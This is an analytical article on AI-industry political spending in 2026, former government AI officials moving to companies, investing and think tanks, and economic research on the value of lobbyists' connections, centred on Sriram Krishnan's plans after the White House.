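Public First, the network that supported Bores, is the main electoral opponent of the pro-innovation groups. Like Leading the Future, it has separate super PACs for each party. By late June 2026, groups on its side, which favour safeguards, had spent nearly $28 million, while pro-innovation groups had spent $22 million.

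Much of that money also comes from the AI industry. Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, had given Public First $20 million by March, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own. Sledge reports that Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with the network on condition that none of it went to elections. Even so, having money for its other work may make it easier for the nonprofit to raise election money elsewhere. WYSU (2026) describes the fight partly as an extension of the two companies' competition for customers, staff and investors. Anthropic could well believe in stronger rules and also expect to cope with them better than its rivals.

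Public First's results were also mixed. It spent the most on Bores, who lost, and $857,000 on a Republican who failed to unseat Moskowitz in Florida. But it also spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, the Republican incumbent in Colorado's 8th district, who lost to the Democrat Manny Rutinel. Rutinel also had help from You Can Push Back, a super PAC that the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen funds to campaign mainly on AI regulation.

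Other opponents have no backing from an AI company, or say they don't need it. The Guardrails Alliance, which calls itself a group of workers and activists, spent $612,000 against Buckhout in North Carolina. Public Citizen, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the AI Now Institute work mainly through research and legal argument.

Conservatives may be the greater obstacle for a body tied to a Republican White House. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill. Many Republicans wanted to protect state powers and child safety laws, and some had long distrusted the large technology companies because of how they policed speech online, so money from Andreessen Horowitz was unlikely to reassure them.

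The White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop a bill on AI transparency. He refused, attacked AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money in his campaign for the state Senate, and won his election in June. A month later, Public First's nonprofit arm announced a $15 million project to win over more people like him (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

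Not every conservative group argues for faster AI development. The Alliance for a Better Future spent just over $1 million on a Republican Senate candidate in Michigan and $810,000 on Susan Collins in Maine, and both lost. In Kansas it bought an ad that promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians would regulate it for their own benefit.

### Would engineers have filled a gap?

The table compares the main pro-innovation groups with the institution that The Information's sources described in June.

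| Group | Legal form | Money | Main tool | Closeness to the administration | Technical staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Super PACs | Over $140 million raised with affiliates by April 2026 | Campaign ads | Shares its aim of preemption but also supports Democrats | No known role |
| Build American AI | 501(c)(4) | About $50 million in cash in August 2026 | Issue ads and supporter lists | Similar aims, no formal tie | No known role |
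| Innovation Council Action | 501(c)(4) | $100 million promised | Campaigning for Trump's AI agenda | Very close, with Sacks's endorsement | No known role |
| America First Policy Institute | 501(c)(3), with a sister 501(c)(4) | Donations | Policy papers and access to officials | Very close | Mostly policy staff |
| Abundance Institute | 501(c)(3) | Donations | Papers and testimony | Close on preemption | Mostly policy staff |
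| Foundation for American Innovation | 501(c)(3) | Donations | Papers and briefings | Friendly, with differences over chips and testing | Some |
| Institute for Progress | 501(c)(3) | Donations, including from Coefficient Giving | Detailed policy designs | Nonpartisan, and opposed on chip exports | Some |
| The planned institution | Unknown | Unknown | Engineering support for the administration's AI plans | Very close, if the sources were right | The core of its staff |

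The last two columns of the table contain the best argument that Krishnan had found a gap. The groups nearest to Trump mainly produce ads, policy papers and introductions, and the think tanks with more technical knowledge disagree with him on important points. No group in the table has both a team of engineers and the White House's full trust. A super PAC, for example, could not give an official much help in determining whether an export package would work in a foreign hospital.

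The groups arguing for faster AI development already had enough money for technical work. The $4.8 million spent on Graham's Senate race would have employed 16 engineers for a year, if each cost $300,000 with overheads. Build American AI's cash in August would have funded a $10 million-a-year institution for five years. The midterms strengthen the case for spending money this way, since more ads seem unlikely to win over people who have just voted against data centres. Even Build American AI's own message needs technical work. The group says data centre companies should cover their costs, but a county can only trust that they will if somebody competent has checked the contract and the load on the grid.

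Others were already doing most of what the institution might have done. The Institute for Progress was designing policies for power and data centres. Companies could send their own engineers to talk to agencies, and in December 2025 the administration had announced the US Tech Force, a programme to bring about 1,000 technologists into government for two-year terms. Preemption already had at least three well-funded backers. It kept failing for lack of votes in Congress, including a 99 to 1 defeat in the Senate, rather than for lack of engineers. A reputation for supporting Trump's plans would also give the institution less access in a Democratic Congress.

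The gap these groups leave looks real but narrow. Another organisation that wrote papers and lobbied for preemption would have added very little. A small team could have been useful for testing export packages, checking grid studies or helping an agency short of specialists, especially if it had started quickly, because Trump's term ends in January 2029.

Few groups combine technical skill with loyalty to the White House, and part of the reason may be that technical analysis can lead people to disagree with it. Researchers at the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation wanted America to build faster, but after looking closely at chips, they opposed selling the best ones to China. These are only two cases, and other experts agree with Krishnan. But if he had hired good engineers and let them follow their own calculations, they might also have disagreed with the White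 House about something.

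## Where do other former AI officials go, and whom does it serve?

AI officials who left government in recent years mostly went into investing, AI companies, think tanks or organisations of their own. Officials of both parties make such moves between government posts and the industries those posts affect, which critics call the revolving door. The June reports suggested Krishnan would start a new organisation, and the October report suggested he would go into investing.

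| Former official | Government work | Later posts |
|---|---|---|
| David Sacks | Trump's AI and crypto czar until March 2026 | Craft Ventures, his venture firm, and co-chair of the president's science council |
| Sihao Huang | Led the AI team at Trump's White House science office | Anthropic, from September 2026 |
| Thomas Lind | Senior adviser to Trump's National Cyber Director | OpenAI, which confirmed the move around the start of October 2026 |
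| Dean Ball | Senior AI adviser at the science office, April to August 2025 | Foundation for American Innovation, then OpenAI from July 2026 |
| Tarun Chhabra | Biden's National Security Council | Anthropic |
| Sasha Baker | Defense Department and National Security Council under Biden | OpenAI |
| Jason Matheny | Biden White House, March 2021 to June 2022 | President of the research institute RAND from July 2022 |
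| Alex Roark | Federal Communications Commission under Biden | Founder of the American Innovation Policy Forum, July 2026 |
| Sriram Krishnan | Trump White House, January 2025 to June 2026 | Reportedly raising a venture fund, with no policy institution launched |

### Back to investing

Sacks's path looks most like Krishnan's. Sacks's firm was reportedly raising a $1 billion fund, which would be twice the size of Krishnan's. 金融界 described a wider exodus of Silicon Valley people from the administration before the November midterms, when officials often leave.

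Sacks kept an advisory role in government, and two executives at his venture capital firm, Craft, help run an advocacy group. Hashim (2026), in *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm*, reported that a Utah company filing lists three directors for Innovation Council Action, which promotes Trump's AI agenda. Two are Craft's president, Mark Woolway, and its chief operating officer, Brian Murray. The third appears to be a consultant who looks after Vice President JD Vance's donors. Craft replied that it doesn't donate to the group and isn't involved in it, and that its employees may sit on nonprofit boards in a personal capacity. Sacks endorsed the group, and it has repeated his arguments against a coordinated slowdown of AI, but the filing doesn't show that he directs it.

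A former official can be tied to a venture firm, an advisory role and a policy group at the same time, and press reports linked Krishnan to all three. The Revolving Door Project had already complained in July that Sacks, who has extensive AI and crypto investments, steered policy to benefit the industry.

### Jobs at AI companies

Huang became Anthropic's head of frontier compute strategy, a role concerned with the computing power behind its most advanced models. In government, he coordinated work on national security, science policy and semiconductors, according to 财联社's *美国AI巨头打响华盛顿关系战* (2026). Lind works on cybersecurity and strategic risk in OpenAI's national security policy team. He previously held several leadership posts at the National Security Agency and specialised in Chinese cyber operations, according to INSA's biography *Thomas Lind*.

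Companies want former officials because the administration can hurt an AI company and has been willing to do so, Michelle Nie Duncan, a visiting fellow at the think tank Center for a New American Security, told Cailian Press (财联社). It can use procurement, export controls or a formal finding that the company is a supply chain risk. The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk during a dispute between them, and a federal appeals court upheld the label in September. Anthropic had added Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, to its board in February.

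Nie Duncan also explained why officials accept. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing for what could be among the largest stock market listings ever, and she thought officials who wanted to shape the rules for AI would often have more influence inside a lab than in government. If she is right, that is troubling, because the more influential job also pays better, and whoever holds it answers to shareholders.

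Some of the hiring has little to do with lobbying. Foreign spies target the leading labs, and in November *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) described how OpenAI and Anthropic were recruiting from the intelligence services to defend themselves. A former counterintelligence officer who stops a theft of model weights helps the company and probably the country too. The same officer may also have useful contacts at the Treasury, so a job title doesn't reliably show why a company hired someone.

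The companies hire Democrats in larger numbers. The Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) lists more than 100 senior Biden officials who went into the AI industry. The group's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) counts 22 of them at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic, 9 at Meta and 3 at Palantir. Morgan Dwyer and Benjamin Schwartz went to OpenAI from the Commerce Department office that subsidised chip factories. Joel Meyer, who set up the first AI task force at Homeland Security, now runs Anthropic's work with civilian federal agencies.

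The researchers searched for former officials at AI companies, so their total cannot show what share of Biden's officials went to one. They also counted consultancies with AI clients and funds that prominently back AI start-ups. The number of Trump officials at these companies is much smaller, at least five by October, mostly because his administration is still in office.

AI companies also hired former Obama officials. In August, Anthropic made Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had worked in Obama's White House, its first chief global affairs officer (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*). A month later, OpenAI hired Jessica Schumer, once chief of staff at Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, to handle policy in the Northeast. She is the daughter of Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate. *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds*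 (Axios, 2026) describes her as one of three state policy hires, who together had ties to both parties.

Hiring from only one party can backfire. Anthropic hired several Biden staff members in early 2025, which annoyed Trump's AI officials, according to Varnham O'Regan's *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach*. By June the company was close to hiring a Republican for its top government relations job. In the first half of 2026 it spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying, compared with OpenAI's $2.22 million, and its outside lobbyists included Ballard Partners, a firm with links to Trump.

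Paul Christiano is harder to classify. He worked at the federal centre that tests AI models under both Biden and Trump. In September, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit linked to OpenAI, appointed him to its board and its safety committee. He is also a non-voting observer on the company's board. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) noted criticism that AI companies recruit officials to influence regulation. A seat on a safety committee is an unlikely way to gain that influence, though his reputation could still make OpenAI look more trustworthy to regulators.

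### Think tanks and new organisations

Dean Ball, the usual example of an official who went to a think tank, now works at OpenAI. He joined the Foundation for American Innovation after about four months in government and remains a nonresident fellow there. On 6 July 2026 he became OpenAI's head of Strategic Futures, a new team that works on legislative proposals and on the company's internal governance. Furman University's *AI in America* lists him in the OpenAI post for an event in January 2027.

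Accounts differ on how much of the AI Action Plan Dean Ball wrote. The Revolving Door Project's profile of Ball calls him the primary author, and also the main architect of Trump's orders on data centre permits and AI exports. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026) calls him a co-author of the plan. Either way, OpenAI stood to gain from policy he wrote, because it needs a great many data centres. The Next Web (2026) remarked that a move like his to OpenAI blurs the line between writing the rules and benefiting from them.

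Ball anticipated the complaint in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He wrote in *That Untravell'd World* that nobody at OpenAI would approve his articles, posts or forthcoming book in advance, and that he would have refused the job otherwise. He made exceptions for lawsuits and confidential company plans. He joined because he could no longer develop his ideas about how labs govern themselves without working at one. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) quotes the company's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, welcoming disagreement. These terms are unusually clear for a corporate job and protect what Ball publishes, but outsiders can't see whether he wins any arguments inside the company.

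In 2024, before he entered government, he and OpenAI both opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests of large models. His views did not change to suit his employer. Companies can often find former officials who already agree with them, so they don't need to pay anyone to change their views.

Jason Matheny has moved both into and out of government. He was the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology before he joined Biden's White House. There he used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a staff-lending law that an outside engineering team could also use, to bring in Benjamin Buchanan from the same centre to help write AI policy. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported criticism that this was a conflict of interest, because both men had ties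 to a nonprofit whose funder was a major investor in Anthropic. The episode shows how a funder's money can reach policy through loaned staff without any lobbying, but it does not show that Buchanan's advice would have been different with another funder.

The American Innovation Policy Forum is the closest Democratic counterpart to the planned institution. Roark and other alumni of the Obama and Biden administrations started it in July 2026 to work out a centre-left position on AI before the 2028 election. Axios' *Obama-Biden alumni launch AI policy initiative* describes a plan to hold listening sessions around the country, turn them into recommendations and have fellows start briefing lawmakers in the autumn. A council of former senior officials advises the fellows. As an example of what goes wrong, Roark cited a huge data centre proposed in Utah in the same month the governor was telling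 people to save water.

The forum and Krishnan's institution would both have worked on data centres and a national framework. Roark proposed to begin by asking communities what worried them, whereas The Information's sources described engineers helping an administration carry out its existing plans. A forum for a party out of power can also work more slowly, because the government it is writing for might not take office until 2029.

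Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, helps lead another new body, RAISE US, which promotes retraining for workers whose jobs AI may change. It partners with OpenAI and Anthropic and is working on a careers website with Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the Republican governor of Arkansas. This work is close to what Krishnan might have meant by "a clear path for Americans" to benefit from AI. The Revolving Door Project objects that the group really wants workers to accept being displaced. Krishnan's institution would have faced the same suspicion if it had taken money from AI companies.

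### What are connections worth?

*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), by Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen, separates the value of lobbyists' connections from the value of their expertise. It uses the lobbying reports that US law requires to follow former congressional staff who became lobbyists, and compares each lobbyist's revenue before and after the politician they had worked for left Congress. A senator's retirement doesn't change how well a lobbyist understands tax law, so a sudden drop in revenue should mostly reflect the lost connection.

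Lobbyists who had worked for a senator lost about 24% of their revenue, or roughly $182,000 a year for a typical lobbyist, when that senator left office. The drop was immediate and lasting, and it was larger when the senator had been more senior or had sat on more powerful committees. Revenue also fell in a small set of cases where the senator left unexpectedly, so it is unlikely that the lobbyists were simply winding down their work at the same time as their senators.

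Clients were evidently paying for access, but the lobbyists kept about three quarters of their revenue, so clients were also paying for expertise, reputation or other contacts. The study measures what clients spend, not what they get for it, and a company can pay a great deal for meetings that don't change any law. It covers registered lobbyists with ties to Congress, whereas Krishnan's ties are to the White House and he would be an investor.

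Later work suggests that connections usually pay lobbyists better than knowledge does. Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi studied what lobbyists do when a politician they know changes committees, in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (2014). If a senator moves from health to defence, a lobbyist who sells knowledge of health policy should stay with health. Many followed the politician to the new subject instead. The economists also found experts whom politicians of both parties listened to, but the extra pay for expertise was less consistent than for connections.

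Connections to staff matter too. Joshua McCrain (2018) found that new lobbyists who knew more of the people still working in Congress earned more in their first year. This is relevant to Krishnan because his daily contacts were largely other aides, and some of them, such as Ryan Baasch, were still in the White House when Krishnan left.

Simon Luechinger and Christoph Moser (2014) studied share prices around Defense Department appointments. A company's shares tended to rise when it hired a former senior official and when one of its own people joined the department. Investors thus expected both kinds of move to benefit the company, although the price rises can't show whether they expected favours or better management.

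If these findings carry over to Krishnan, his connections will be worth most to investors during the roughly two years Trump has left in office. A venture fund typically runs for about ten years, so a sensible endowment would invest with him only if it also trusted his judgement about companies.

Critics worry more about what officials do while still in office. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and that those patents seemed to be of lower quality. More reassuringly, Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) found that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later took private jobs had generally been tougher in enforcement, perhaps because a tough record demonstrates skill to employers. But there were signs of leniency among some who went to firms that defend clients against the commission.

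The difference may lie in what a future employer wants and can observe. A patent examiner can do a favour for one firm, while a prosecutor attracts law firms by winning cases. Krishnan's work on national policy is not much like either job. It produced no long series of similar decisions for researchers to compare, so they cannot run the same test on him.

### Do think tanks change policy?

The evidence here is thinner, partly because think tanks often recommend what a government already wants to do, and can then claim credit for a policy that would have happened anyway. Andrew Rich argued in *Think Tanks, Public Policy, and the Politics of Expertise* (2004) that experts have most influence early, while politicians are still defining a problem. Once the sides have formed, politicians mostly use research to argue for their own side. By that reasoning, an institution that opened in late 2026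 would have come late to the debate over preemption, where both parties had taken positions, but perhaps in time for newer questions such as how to judge whether a model is dangerous.

Better evidence comes from bills that outsiders write. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez (2014) compared state legislation with model bills from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that brings legislators and companies together. Legislators with less experience and less staff were more likely to copy the model bills. The council is not quite a think tank, but the same mechanism applies. Outside work has the most influence where officials lack the time or skill to do their own. A county commission with no engineer would be easier to influence than the Treasury and less able to spot a bad recommendation.

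Think tanks can also influence policy by supplying officials. Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, used to sit on the board of the Foundation for American Innovation, and the Revolving Door Project found others formerly at the think tank in the National Security Council, the State Department and the federal AI testing centre. Once in government, they can present their research in meetings to colleagues who might never have read it. Engineers from Krishnan's institution might have had their greatest effect by later taking government jobs.

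### The case against Krishnan, and the replies

The Revolving Door Project's August profile of Krishnan presents the policies he worked on alongside his years at technology companies and Andreessen Horowitz, and the political donations of that firm's founders. It also quotes him at the 2026 Hill & Valley Forum, a gathering of technology investors and politicians, where he said the administration had tried to undo Biden's approach and make it easier for "our builders" to build data centres. The profile implies that a man from the industry wrote its policy and will keep writing it as an outside adviser.

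Most of the facts are on record, but they support a weaker charge than the word "villains" in the title suggests. The profile names no decision in which Krishnan favoured a company he had a stake in. His policies are consistent with the theory that he served his old firm, but equally with the theory that Trump's team picked him because he already believed in fast development. His critics can't show that the hope of a later job shaped his advice. He was interested in starting a fund before he joined the White House, so the job didn't give him the idea, but he may have known while he was writing AI policy that he would later invest in AI.

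The critics' best evidence is the plan for a fund that draws on his policy experience, which emerged five weeks after the profile. That plan is much closer to selling connections than anything in the August article.

His defenders can reply that a government short of technical people can't expect them to stay for their whole careers. Ball stayed about four months, Sacks just over a year and Krishnan eighteen months. If public service meant giving up AI work for years afterwards, many engineers would never join, and the government would rely even more on what companies chose to tell it.

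The Revolving Door Project accepts that attacks on the civil service may have pushed some Biden officials out of jobs they had meant to keep, but says that capable people can find work outside AI, or at least outside government relations. That is fair to ask of a generalist who becomes a lobbyist, but less fair to ask of a chip specialist like Huang, whose skills are worth most to the few companies that buy chips in enormous numbers. A rule against lobbying former colleagues would deal with the main danger and still let him work.

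Some people who disagreed with Krishnan, including people worried about the risks of advanced AI, praised his openness. This counts in his favour as an official, because an adviser who listens to opponents is more likely to hear about his own mistakes. It has little bearing on his next job, because a fund manager, however approachable, owes his first duty to his investors.

Government needs technical staff, so there is good reason to let people move between it and industry, but the research on lobbyists is a reason to watch what they sell afterwards. The institution would have been easier to defend than the fund on both counts. If the institution's engineers had published a study of a power grid, even a county that opposed the administration could have used it. But private advice to a company in Krishnan's portfolio on how to handle regulators would benefit that company and the fund's investors.
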